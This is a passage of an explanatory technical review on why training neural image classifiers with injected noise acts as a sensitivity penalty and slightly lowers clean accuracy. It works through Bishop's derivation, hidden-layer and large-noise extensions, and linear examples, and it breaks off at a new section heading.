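# The accuracy–robustness trade-off in neural networks: does regularisation by injected noise explain small losses of clean accuracy?

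## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the loss to be explained

A neural network classifier maps an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of labels. Training adjusts the network's many numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs match the correct labels on a collection of examples. Networks that do this well often fail when sensor noise, blur or deliberate tampering changes the input slightly. Over the past decade, researchers have developed many ways to make networks robust, meaning less likely to fail under such changes. More robust networks usually make somewhat more mistakes on unaltered inputs, which researchers call the accuracy–robustness trade-off.

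Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) found a mild trade-off in an experiment at the German Aerospace Center, reported in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network of modest size, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. After ordinary training, the network classified about 93% of the test pictures correctly. The researchers then added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels fully dark or fully bright, to part or all of the training set and trained again, ten times for each mixture. The strongest noise changed one pixel in five. At that setting, accuracy on clean test pictures fell to about 91%. On test pictures with the same noise, the ordinary network was right about 25% of the time, while networks trained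 with noise in as few as 10 to 20% of their pictures reached about 91%.

Most engineers would accept that trade-off, but it is not obvious why clean accuracy should fall by two points. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, this means the ordinary network classifies about 200 more pictures correctly than the noise-trained one. Both networks are tested on the same pictures and have the same number of weights. In every run except the fully corrupted one, the noise-trained network also trained on more than 11,000 clean examples.

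### Measuring the loss

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated perturbation, and the figure means little until someone states the perturbation. The clean-accuracy loss is the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary model minus that of the robust model, in percentage points. (The training loss, which shares only the word, is the error score that training tries to make small.)

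Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench* that papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but leave out the ordinary model's accuracy, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy cannot tell whether the loss was two points or ten. The size of the loss also depends on which ordinary model counts as "comparable". It could be the best published model for the task, the best from the same year, or one with the same architecture. Only the same-architecture comparison comes close to isolating the effect of robust training, because the others also include any accuracy the robust model loses by having an older or smaller design. Bunzel subtracts the ordinary model's accuracy from the robust model's, the reverse of the order used here, so losses in *VanillaBench* are negative.

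A classifier can be stable without being correct. One that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly stable, because no perturbation changes its answer, but on ten equally common classes it scores 10% on both clean and perturbed inputs. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, therefore defines the chance that a prediction stays the same separately from the chance that it stays right. Liu also distinguishes perturbations that preserve the true class from those that change it. If a perturbation turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, a classifier that still answers "3" is stable but wrong.

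### Random noise and adversaries

Robustness to random noise is an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as the probability of a correct answer when nature draws the corruption, with no knowledge of the classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Pr(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the input, $y$ its correct label, and $c$ a corruption from the set $C$ of those that occur in practice. Robustness to an adversary is a worst-case measure, because the adversary knows the classifier and may pick the most damaging change to each input within a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$. The size of a change is measured by a norm. One common limit caps the change to every colour value at 8 steps out of 255, and another caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. In *Lipschitz Thinking*,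 Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) count an input towards robust accuracy at limit $\varepsilon$ only if the classifier gets it right and no change within $\varepsilon$ alters the answer. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is clean accuracy, and robust accuracy cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows.

That fall is measured on one model, across two kinds of input. It is separate from the trade-off, in which the loss of clean accuracy is measured between two models on the same clean inputs.

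The two kinds of robustness differ so much mostly because images have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Suppose the classifier's score near some picture changes fastest along one direction. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, or $55\sigma$, but it moves the picture only about $\sigma$ along that direction. An adversarial perturbation of the same length can lie entirely along it and do roughly 55 times as much damage to the score. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, set out to explain the same pattern, in which classifiers that break under worst-case perturbations are often fairly robust to random noise. They prove bounds for the range between random and worst-case perturbations, which depend on how sharply the classifier's decision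 boundary curves.

Robustness to random noise and robustness to adversaries are connected. If random noise sometimes causes an error, an adversary allowed to make changes of that size can cause one too. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) builds on this link and reports that training on Gaussian noise moderately improves robustness to adversaries. Transfer in the other direction is less dependable. The same paper reports that adversarial training made networks markedly worse on fog and changes of contrast. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that the adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers they tested mostly did worse on corrupted photographs than ordinary ones. Anyone claiming that robustness reduces accuracy therefore needs to specify the kind of robustness.

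### Where the noise goes in

Noise injection means adding random values somewhere in a network's computation. The values can go into the input, into the activations (the intermediate results that each layer hands to the next) or into the weights. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, treat the input as layer zero, so that one formula covers both inputs and activations:

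$$\tilde{h}_k = \hat{h}_k + n_k, \qquad n_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_k^2 I)$$

Here $\hat{h}_k$ is what layer $k$ would pass on without noise, $n_k$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, independent in each coordinate, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise variance. Researchers have also long added noise to the weights. Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Power of Noise*, describe early experiments in which jittering the weights during training, to imitate noisy synapses, made networks more tolerant of internal faults.

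When noise is injected matters as much as where. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) lists methods that inject it during training, such as dropout, which switches off random activations, and others that perturb the input at prediction. Noise at prediction can directly cause a wrong answer, even on a clean input. Noise confined to training can affect clean accuracy only through the weights it produces. The CIFAR-10 experiment used noise only during training, so its two-point loss comes from the trained weights.

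Salt-and-pepper noise is also slightly harder to analyse theoretically than Gaussian noise. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) show in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* that it shifts pixels towards mid-grey on average, whereas Gaussian noise averages to zero and leads to simpler formulas.

Adversarial training, one of two other methods often discussed alongside noise injection, replaces random perturbations with chosen ones. For each training example, an algorithm searches within the limit $\varepsilon$ for the change that raises the training loss most, and the network then trains on the changed example. Because the search is only approximate, the method carries no guarantee, and as Brau and colleagues note, researchers can test the trained network only against the attacks they know.

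At prediction time, randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, and returns the class the network predicts most often. The larger that class's share of the predictions, the larger the radius within which no perturbation can change the answer. This guarantee holds with high probability, and each prediction requires running the network many times.

### Fitting a curve to ten readings

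Regularisation is any change to training that favours simpler or smoother functions over a closer fit to the training data. A small example shows why this is useful and how it can go wrong.

Suppose the temperature rises smoothly from 10 °C at dawn to 20 °C at midday and falls back to 10 °C at dusk, and someone tries to recover this curve from ten evenly spaced thermometer readings, each wrong by up to a degree. A straight line fitted to the readings is nearly flat at about 16 °C, some four degrees too low at midday. This is underfitting, because the line misses even the readings it was fitted to. An underfitted classifier similarly has low accuracy on its own training examples. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients passes through all ten readings exactly, thermometer errors included, but may swing by several degrees between them, especially near the ends of the day. Having no error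 on the training data but large errors elsewhere is called overfitting.

If we repeat the exercise on another day with the same true temperatures and fresh thermometer errors, the straight line barely moves and is again four degrees too low at midday. This repeatable error is bias. The polynomial changes shape considerably, and the error from its dependence on the particular readings is variance. We can compromise between the two fits with a regulariser, for example by keeping the flexible polynomial but adding to its fitting error a penalty proportional to the square of its slope. A weak penalty removes the wildest swings and adds almost no bias at midday. A stronger one starts to flatten the midday peak, and an overwhelming one leaves a horizontal line. Each increase in the penalty reduces variance but adds bias, so the total error falls only while the variance removed exceeds the bias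 added.

In large neural networks, more flexibility does not always mean more overfitting. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) reviews double descent, in which test error rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit all its training data, then falls again as the network grows beyond that size. The paper also compares standard regularisers on ten datasets and reports many cases where regularisation made results worse.

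This makes the two-point loss of clean accuracy more puzzling. The ordinary ResNet-18 reached more than 99% accuracy on its training images and about 93% on unseen images. By the textbook account, such a gap signals some overfitting, and a mild regulariser should have narrowed it and raised clean accuracy. Noise sometimes has this effect. When Wiemann and colleagues added noise in only one out of every few passes through the training data, their networks became more accurate on clean images than networks trained on clean images alone. An explanation of the loss must therefore allow for cases with no loss, as well as for adversarially trained models, which can lose more than ten points.

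### The candidate explanations

The literature offers five.

- Averaged over many draws, injected noise adds to the training loss a sensitivity penalty, a term that grows with the squared derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input, and the network gives up some accuracy to keep those derivatives small.
- Noise has other effects on training besides its average: Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, argue that it makes the individual training steps erratic in a lopsided way, with occasional very large jumps, and that this degrades the network.
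- The data distribution may itself set the two goals against each other, because classes overlap or lie close together, or because the features that best predict the label are ones that a small perturbation can destroy.
- A function that is both accurate and robust may exist, but finding it takes more training examples, or representing it takes more parameters, than the network has.
- The training objective may ask for the wrong thing, for instance for an unchanged answer at distances where the true class has already changed, in which case a better objective would lose less.

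Several of these explanations can hold at once, and the first and third almost have to be considered together. In the temperature example, the slope penalty did harm only because the true curve has a peak. If the day had been equally warm throughout, a horizontal line would have been correct and the penalty would have done no harm. Similarly, a penalty on sensitivity lowers clean accuracy only where the most accurate classifier changes quickly near real inputs, which depends on the data. The amount of data also matters. With few examples there is more variance for the penalty to remove, so a penalty that helps a network trained on a thousand pictures may hurt one trained on a million. The penalty in the first explanation comes from averaging over random perturbations, whereas adversarial training searches for the worst one, so evidence that the penalty accounts for a two-point loss under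 noise is not yet evidence that it accounts for a ten-point loss under adversarial training.

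## How injected noise becomes a penalty on sensitivity

Averaging the training loss over noise added to a network's inputs produces a penalty on sensitivity, even though engineers do not write one into the loss. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, gave the derivation that most later work builds on. Tikhonov regularisation is a family of methods that add squared derivatives of a function to its fitting error. The slope penalty on the temperature curve is one example.

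### Averaging over the noise

Take a network with a single output $y(x)$, a correct value $t$ and the squared error $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$. During training the network receives $x+\xi$ in place of $x$, where the coordinates of the noise $\xi$ are independent, average to zero and have variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the output, with $y$ and its derivatives taken at the clean input:

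$$y(x+\xi) \approx y + \sum_i \xi_i\,\partial_i y + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\,\partial_{ij}y$$

Putting this into the squared error, and keeping only terms with at most two factors of noise, gives

$$\tfrac12(y-t)^2 + (y-t)\sum_i\xi_i\,\partial_i y + \tfrac12\Big(\sum_i\xi_i\,\partial_i y\Big)^2 + \tfrac12(y-t)\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\,\partial_{ij}y$$

Now average over many draws. A single $\xi_i$ averages to zero, and so does a product of two different coordinates, because they are independent. Only the squares $\xi_i^2$ survive, and each averages to $\sigma^2$:

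$$\tfrac12(y-t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i(\partial_i y)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}(y-t)\sum_i\partial_{ii}y$$

This is the error on the clean input plus a squared-slope term and a second-derivative term. The squared slopes appear because noise pushes the output too high on some draws and too low on others, and squaring stops these errors from cancelling. (Bishop prints the second-derivative term with an extra factor of ½. It is probably a slip, since the corresponding formula for classifiers in the same paper lacks it.)

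The approximation is accurate when the noise is small but not when it is large. For example, if the output is $x^2$, the input is 1, the correct value is 1.5 and the noise is Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.1$, the clean error is 0.125. The squared-slope term adds 0.02 and the second-derivative term subtracts 0.005, so the formula gives 0.14. The exact average is 0.14015. With $\sigma = 1$, the formula gives 1.625 and the exact average is 3.125.

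### Why the second-derivative term drops out

The second-derivative term makes a poor penalty because it can be negative. Where the output is slightly too low, a network could reduce this term without limit by making its output curve upwards ever more sharply. Bishop therefore considers only the minimum of the total error.

With enough data, we can average over all the targets that occur with each input $x$ to get $\langle t\,|\,x\rangle$. The second-derivative term then depends on the targets only through $y(x)-\langle t\,|\,x\rangle$. Without noise, a sufficiently flexible network minimises the squared error by making this difference zero everywhere, though individual errors can still be large. If 70% of annotators label a blurred picture "cat" (1) and the rest do not (0), the best output is 0.7. It differs from each label by 0.3 or 0.7, but these errors average to zero.

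Adding noise moves the best function by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$. At the new minimum the difference is therefore of order $\sigma^2$, and since the second-derivative term already carries a factor of $\sigma^2$, its value is of order $\sigma^4$. The expansion has already discarded terms of that size. What remains is

$$\tilde E = E + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla_x y\|^2$$

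where $E$ is the clean error. With several outputs, the penalty sums the squares of every entry in the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The noise variance sets the strength of the penalty. The argument assumes small noise, plentiful data and a model flexible enough to reach the average target at every input.

It also has a gap. Bishop calculates how far the noise moves the network's weights, which depends on the gradient of the added terms with respect to the weights, and a term can be zero at some point and still have a gradient there. Suppose the true curve is a wave, $\sin(\omega x)$, and the inputs are spread evenly along a long line. With unlimited noisy data, the best function is the same wave with its height multiplied by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$. Minimising the clean error plus the squared-slope penalty instead divides the height by $1+\omega^2\sigma^2$.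 For $\omega\sigma = 0.2$, the noise lowers the peaks by about 2%, while the penalty lowers them by almost 4%. The penalty's effect is in the right direction and grows with $\sigma^2$ as it should, but in this case it is about twice as large as that of the noise.

In *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, An (1996) derived the training objectives for several kinds of noise and concluded that input noise adds penalty terms "related to, but distinct from" those of ordinary regularisation. Weak noise added to the network's output changes the objective only by a constant, so it cannot improve performance on new data; to regularise, noise must pass through the function that the network is learning.

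### Classifiers, and two names for one term

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. For a yes-or-no output $y$ between 0 and 1, Bishop's argument leaves the penalty

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{\|\nabla_x y\|^2}{y(1-y)}$$

Networks normally produce $y$ by passing a raw score $a$ through an S-shaped curve whose slope is $y(1-y)$. In terms of the score, the penalty is $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y(1-y)\|\nabla_x a\|^2$. The factor $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence, so steep scores are penalised most near the decision boundary, although the penalty written in terms of $y$ seems to weigh most heavily on confident predictions. The penalty can shrink because the score becomes less steep or the prediction becomes more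 confident.

Recent papers do not agree on a name for the penalty. Many call it a Jacobian or gradient penalty, while Wiemann and colleagues call the effect of Gaussian noise a curvature penalty. To second order, small noise with zero mean adds $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the trace of $\nabla_x^2 L$ to any smooth loss $L$. This matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is the loss Hessian, and its trace measures how sharply the loss curves around the input. The chain rule splits it in two:

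$$\nabla_x^2 L = J^\top H J + \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k}\,\nabla_x^2 f_k$$

Here $f_k$ are the network's raw outputs, $J$ is their Jacobian, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. For squared error $H$ is the identity matrix, so $J^\top H J$ gives the squared slopes and the sum over $k$ gives Bishop's second-derivative term. The names therefore describe the same quantity whenever the second-derivative term is negligible. A straight line $f = ax$ has no curvature, but its loss $\tfrac12(ax-t)^2$ has curvature $a^2$ in $x$, which comes entirely from the slope. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the two penalties are identical within each piece.

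Wiemann and colleagues use the word "Jacobian" only for salt-and-pepper noise. Because this noise shifts pixels towards mid-grey on average, the first-order term no longer cancels. This term is the first-order change in loss as the picture fades slightly towards grey, and it can be positive or negative. The paper bounds it by a product that includes the length of the loss gradient, but an upper bound on a term that may be negative does not show that training shortens the gradient. The second-order part of their expansion still contains the squared-slope penalty.

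### Noise in the hidden layers

Camuto and colleagues extend the derivation to networks with Gaussian noise in every layer except the last. Noise injected at layer $k$ travels through all the later layers, so what matters is $J_k$, the Jacobian of the final outputs with respect to that layer's activations. Averaging over all the noise gives a remainder plus the penalty

$$R = \frac12\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J_k^\top H J_k\big)$$

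where $L$ now stands for the number of layers. The $k=0$ term is the input-noise penalty. For a classifier trained on cross-entropy, $H$ depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the correct label, and $R$ is never negative. The remainder contains the second-derivative terms and everything of higher order.

Camuto and colleagues interpret $R$ as a penalty on high frequencies. Frequency here means how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes, not fine detail in a picture. The slope of the wave $A\sin(\omega x)$ is $A\omega\cos(\omega x)$, whose square averages $A^2\omega^2/2$, so the wave adds $\sigma^2A^2\omega^2/4$ to the loss, and doubling its frequency quadruples the penalty. A network trained under this penalty can keep slow, broad variation with little added loss, but rapid wiggles add much more, whether they come from errors in the training data or from the true function.

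The penalty is also uneven across layers. By the chain rule, the derivative of layer 3 with respect to layer 2 is a factor in $J_0$, $J_1$ and $J_2$, whereas the derivative of layer 1 with respect to the input appears only in $J_0$. Layers near the output should therefore end up smoother than those near the input. To check this, the researchers trained six-layer ReLU networks to reproduce sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. With noise of variance 0.1 in each layer but the last, the networks learned functions with weaker high-frequency components than ordinary networks, and their active weights were smaller in each successive layer towards the output. The ordinary networks' weights showed no such pattern.

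Camuto and colleagues tested whether $R$ accounts for the effect of noise in practice. They trained some networks with noise and others without noise but with $R$ added to the loss. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a noise variance of 0.1, the test losses of the two groups followed similar curves throughout training, for both convolutional and fully connected networks. In a smaller network, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights also evolved similarly, which suggests that the weights followed similar paths during training.

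They also measured the remainder, using fully connected networks with 256 units per layer. At the start of training, $R$ was larger than the remainder for all 250 random initialisations and for noise variances from 0.1 to 4. It stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. This is good evidence that the penalty dominates early in training, but a remainder smaller than $R$ can still matter, and 100 steps is a short part of a training run.

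Weight noise and dropout fit the same scheme, with some adjustments. According to *Architecture-Independent Approximation of Functions*, small weight noise adds a penalty of $\sigma^2/2$ times the second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. Squared first derivatives of the output approximate these second derivatives, so training favours functions that change little when the weights do. In *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026) show that adding independent weight noise for each example in a linear layer is equivalent to adding noise with variance $\sigma^2\|x\|^2$ to the layer's output, where $x$ is its input. In their small convolutional network, this noise cut the test error on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, from 69.9% to 62.4%. Dropout multiplies activations by random values,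 which Camuto and colleagues' formula covers if the noise variance at each unit scales with the square of its activation $h$. If dropout keeps each activation with probability $q$ and divides those it keeps by $q$, the average activation stays the same and the variance is $h^2(1-q)/q$. At the common setting $q = \tfrac12$, the noise is as large as the activation, so a small-noise expansion is at best a rough guide to dropout.

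### A simplified network without the small-noise assumption

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, avoid the expansion by studying a simpler model. In their random feature model, a two-layer network has a first layer of fixed random weights $F$, and training adjusts only the output weights $w$. Each training example appears in $\ell$ copies, each with its own Gaussian noise. The number of examples, inputs and hidden units all grow to infinity in fixed proportion, and $\ell$ then grows too, but more slowly. In this limit, training on the noisy copies performs exactly like training on clean data with a modified activation function and the extra penalty

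$$\tfrac12\,\hat\mu_1^2\,\|Fw\|^2 + \tfrac12\,\mu_3^2\,\|w\|^2$$

A ridge penalty is a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Dhifallah and Lu call this one weighted because $F$ makes it penalise some directions of $w$ more than others. The constant $\hat\mu_1$ measures the strength of the linear part of a hidden unit's response to the noise, and $\mu_3$ measures the rest of the response. If the activation function is linear, $\mu_3$ is zero, $\hat\mu_1$ equals the standard deviation of the noise, and $Fw$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The formula then reduces to Bishop's squared-slope penalty for noise of any size.

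The result assumes that replacing the outputs of the nonlinear hidden units with Gaussian variables that have matching averages and correlations leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit. A proof exists for a special case without noise, and Dhifallah and Lu conjecture that the equivalence extends to noisy inputs. Their simulations support the conjecture, with measured errors very close to the predicted ones for 700 input dimensions, 180 noisy copies per example and noise as large as the inputs. However, the inputs are Gaussian and the first layer is not trained, so it is unclear how far the formula applies to a trained image classifier.

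In this model, a large enough network can also memorise a fixed set of noisy copies, including the noise. Without noise, the double-descent peak in test error occurs at one hidden unit per training example. With $\ell$ noisy copies of each example, the peak moves to $\ell$ hidden units per example, because the network needs that many to fit every copy exactly. Drawing fresh noise on every pass makes memorisation harder, since 100 passes supply 100 copies of each example.

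### Large noise

For real networks, the Taylor expansion is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the output changes noticeably. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, point out that averaging over Gaussian noise is mathematically the same as letting heat spread through a material, and that the quality of the approximation depends on how smooth the network is overall. For example, averaging the wave $\sin(\omega x)$ over the noise multiplies its height by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, which the expansion replaces with $1-\omega^2\sigma^2/2$. When $\omega\sigma = 0.1$, both factors are 0.995. When $\omega\sigma = 2$, the true factor is 0.14, but the expansion gives −1, which turns the wave upside down.

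By this standard, the noise in the CIFAR-10 experiment at the German Aerospace Center may not be small. It turns one pixel in five fully dark or bright, which changes each colour value by a root-mean-square 0.22 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and few classifiers are close to linear over changes that large.

Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, gives a decomposition that needs no expansion. For squared error, and for random changes of any size that turn $x$ into $x'$, the average error at a given input is exactly

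$$(t-y(x))^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(y(x')-y(x))^2\big] - 2\,(t-y(x))\,\mathbb{E}\big[y(x')-y(x)\big]$$

The middle term penalises the actual change in output without using derivatives, so in this sense noise of any size penalises sensitivity. The last term depends on both the change in output and the fitting error. Averaged over the data, it vanishes if the output equals the average target or does not change under the noise. Large noise generally moves the best function well away from the average target, so the last term can then matter. Leen warns against raising the noise variance to imitate a very strong derivative penalty, because terms of order $\sigma^4$ then make the approximation inaccurate.

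The two-term approximation may hold under larger noise in ReLU networks. Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) note in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* that the expansion may not converge when the noise is large, but that with squared error and linear units every term beyond the second is exactly zero. They expect the two-term formula to hold for piecewise-linear networks, which include ReLU networks, even under large noise. This is plausible only while the noise rarely moves an input from one linear piece to another. They acknowledge that such crossings add corrections, though these did not change their qualitative findings.

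### Finite data and networks that fit it exactly

Bishop's argument assumes plentiful data, whereas modern networks often fit all their training examples exactly. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) point out in *Staying on the Manifold* that the second-derivative term then vanishes simply because the error $y-t$ is zero at every training point. This also closes the gap in Bishop's argument, at least for very weak noise. A large network has many weight settings that fit the data perfectly, and their noisy training losses differ only through the squared slopes. Training with noise therefore selects the fit that is flattest around the training examples.

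A network that is flat around its training examples need not be flat elsewhere. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that noise penalises the gradient at the training points, while ordinary regularisation usually penalises it for all inputs. In their example, a network with 671 weights was trained on only 31 points in two dimensions. After long training on clean data, it drew a contorted boundary between the two classes. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made the boundary much smoother. The 31 noisy points cover much of the two-dimensional space, whereas most of the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 pictures lies far from any example.

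Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, identify the function that minimises the average squared error for a finite training set and noise of any size. For Gaussian noise it is a weighted average of the training targets:

$$y^*(x) = \frac{\sum_i t_i\,e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Statisticians call this kernel regression. If the distances between training pictures are much larger than the noise, the nearest picture dominates the sum almost everywhere, so the formula returns that picture's label. Its output barely changes around each training picture, which makes the sensitivity penalty close to zero, and it makes no mistakes on the training set.

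Real networks do not reach this function. In one of Koistinen and Holmstrom's experiments, small networks learned to separate two overlapping classes from 176 examples. Their average error on new inputs was 21.0% after ordinary training and 14.5% after training with noise. Kernel regression, which exactly minimises this kind of noisy training loss, had an error of 16.4%, and the best possible classifier had 11.6%. Since the noise-trained networks did better than kernel regression, their architecture must also have shaped the result, by limiting which functions they could represent or were likely to find.

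The penalty also depends on the direction of the noise. Jacobsen and colleagues start from the common assumption that real data lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, of far fewer dimensions than the input space. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise is then almost perpendicular to this surface and mostly produces inputs unlike any real one. The penalty includes slopes both along the surface and away from it, but only the slopes along it describe how the output changes from one realistic picture to another. Jacobsen and colleagues project the noise onto the surface's tangent directions, so the penalty contains only those slopes.

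These results all concern the average loss and the weights that minimise it. Leen notes that the noisy and the penalised loss may behave differently during training even when they share a minimum. Each training step also uses a limited batch of examples, so the first-order effects of the noise do not fully cancel. Levi and colleagues estimate that the remaining effect shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, whereas the penalty does not depend on batch size.

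## Why the penalty lowers clean accuracy, and why the loss starts small

Given plentiful data and a flexible enough network, ordinary training finds the function with the lowest possible clean error. A penalty that moves the network to any other function must raise that error. A weak penalty raises it very little, because the error is almost flat near its minimum. The network can therefore become noticeably less sensitive to its input before its clean error rises noticeably. This is the strongest argument that regularisation causes the small losses of clean accuracy.

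### A small move away from the minimum

Suppose the weights $w^*$ minimise the clean error $E(w)$, and noise adds the penalty $\sigma^2R(w)$, where $R$ is half the average squared slope of the output. At $w^*$ the gradient of $E$ is zero, but the gradient of $R$, written $g$, usually is not. Bishop calculates how far weak noise moves the minimum:

$$\Delta w \approx -\sigma^2A^{-1}g$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean error with respect to the weights. The weights move furthest in directions where the error rises slowly.

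Bishop's calculation stops at the weights. Expanding $R$ and $E$ around $w^*$ gives the effect on sensitivity and on clean error:

$$R(w^*+\Delta w)-R(w^*)\approx-\sigma^2\,g^\top A^{-1}g$$

$$E(w^*+\Delta w)-E(w^*)\approx\tfrac12\sigma^4\,g^\top A^{-1}g$$

The clean error has no term in $\sigma^2$ because its gradient at $w^*$ is zero. Doubling the noise variance therefore doubles the fall in sensitivity and quadruples the rise in clean error. If only a fifth of the training examples carry weak noise, the penalty is a fifth as strong and the rise in clean error is 1/25 as large.

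Many large networks have weights that can change without affecting the error, in which case $A$ has no inverse. Such a network can reduce its sensitivity by changing those weights, so the penalty need not raise its clean error.

Bishop drops the second-derivative term from the penalty. This can change $g$, and so the size of both effects, but not the powers of $\sigma$. The exact effect of the noise is known for the wave $\sin(\omega x)$, and it confirms these powers. At $\omega\sigma=0.2$, training with noise reduces the average squared slope by 3.9% and produces a clean squared error equal to 0.04% of the wave's variance. Doubling the noise variance roughly doubles the first figure, to 7.7%, and quadruples the second, to 0.15%.

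The same pattern appears outside neural networks. In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) study decisions that guard against errors in estimated probabilities, where a parameter $\delta$ sets the amount of protection. With unlimited data and small $\delta$, the decision moves in proportion to $\delta$ and the average reward falls in proportion to $\delta^2$, while the variance of the reward falls in proportion to $\delta$. In one example, an investor chose among ten assets using 50 months of returns. Protection cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its average by 0.07%. The theorem requires concave rewards, which have a single peak. A network's loss generally lacks the equivalent convex shape, so the theorem supports the argument for networks only close to a minimum.

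Comparing $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma^4$ makes the trade-off look slightly better than it is. To second order, noise at prediction increases the error by $R$ times the variance of that noise. If the variance is the same as in training, training with noise reduces this increase by $\sigma^4g^\top A^{-1}g$, and the rise in clean error cancels half of that reduction. The trade-off is much more favourable when the noise is stronger at prediction than in training.

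### Features that vary little are lost first

A linear model with two inputs shows where the extra error comes from. Let the correct output be $x_1+x_2$, so both true weights are 1. The inputs are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for $x_1$ and 0.01 for $x_2$, and data are unlimited. Adding noise to an input of variance $\lambda$ raises its variance to $\lambda+\sigma^2$ but leaves its covariance with the output unchanged, so the best weight shrinks from $w$ to $w\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. On clean inputs, the mean squared error rises by

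$$\sum_j\lambda_j\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_j+\sigma^2}\Big)^2w_j^2$$

A linear model has no second derivatives, so this formula is exact for noise of any size.

| Noise variance σ² | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Fall in squared slope | Rise in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 9% | 0.00008 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 38% | 0.0026 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 58% | 0.0165 |

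At $\sigma^2=0.01$ the model's error is about a quarter of one per cent of the variance of the correct output, which is 1.01, and the model is 38% less sensitive. Nearly all of that error comes from $x_2$, whose weight has halved while the weight on $x_1$ has barely changed. The $\sigma^4$ rule no longer holds here, because the noise is now as large as the variation in $x_2$. Raising the noise variance from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the error by 31, not 100. At $\sigma^2=0.1$ the model has lost most of $x_2$, and $x_1$ contributes as much to the error as $x_2$ does. The error from $x_2$ can't exceed 0.01, however strong the noise becomes.

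Ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a ridge penalty, behaves this way. Hastie (2020) shows in *Ridge Regularization* that training on many noisy copies of $n$ examples approximates a ridge penalty of strength $n\sigma^2$. The penalty shrinks the principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the inputs, and it shrinks those with the least variance the most.

In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the combinations of pixels that vary least are mostly fine detail. Noise should therefore remove a network's use of fine detail before its use of broad shapes and colours. Losing this detail lowers clean accuracy only if it helps to tell the classes apart. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, removing the weight on it does not lower clean accuracy. As Jacobsen and colleagues point out, most Gaussian noise in high dimensions points in directions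 in which the clean data hardly vary.

### Only near-ties change class

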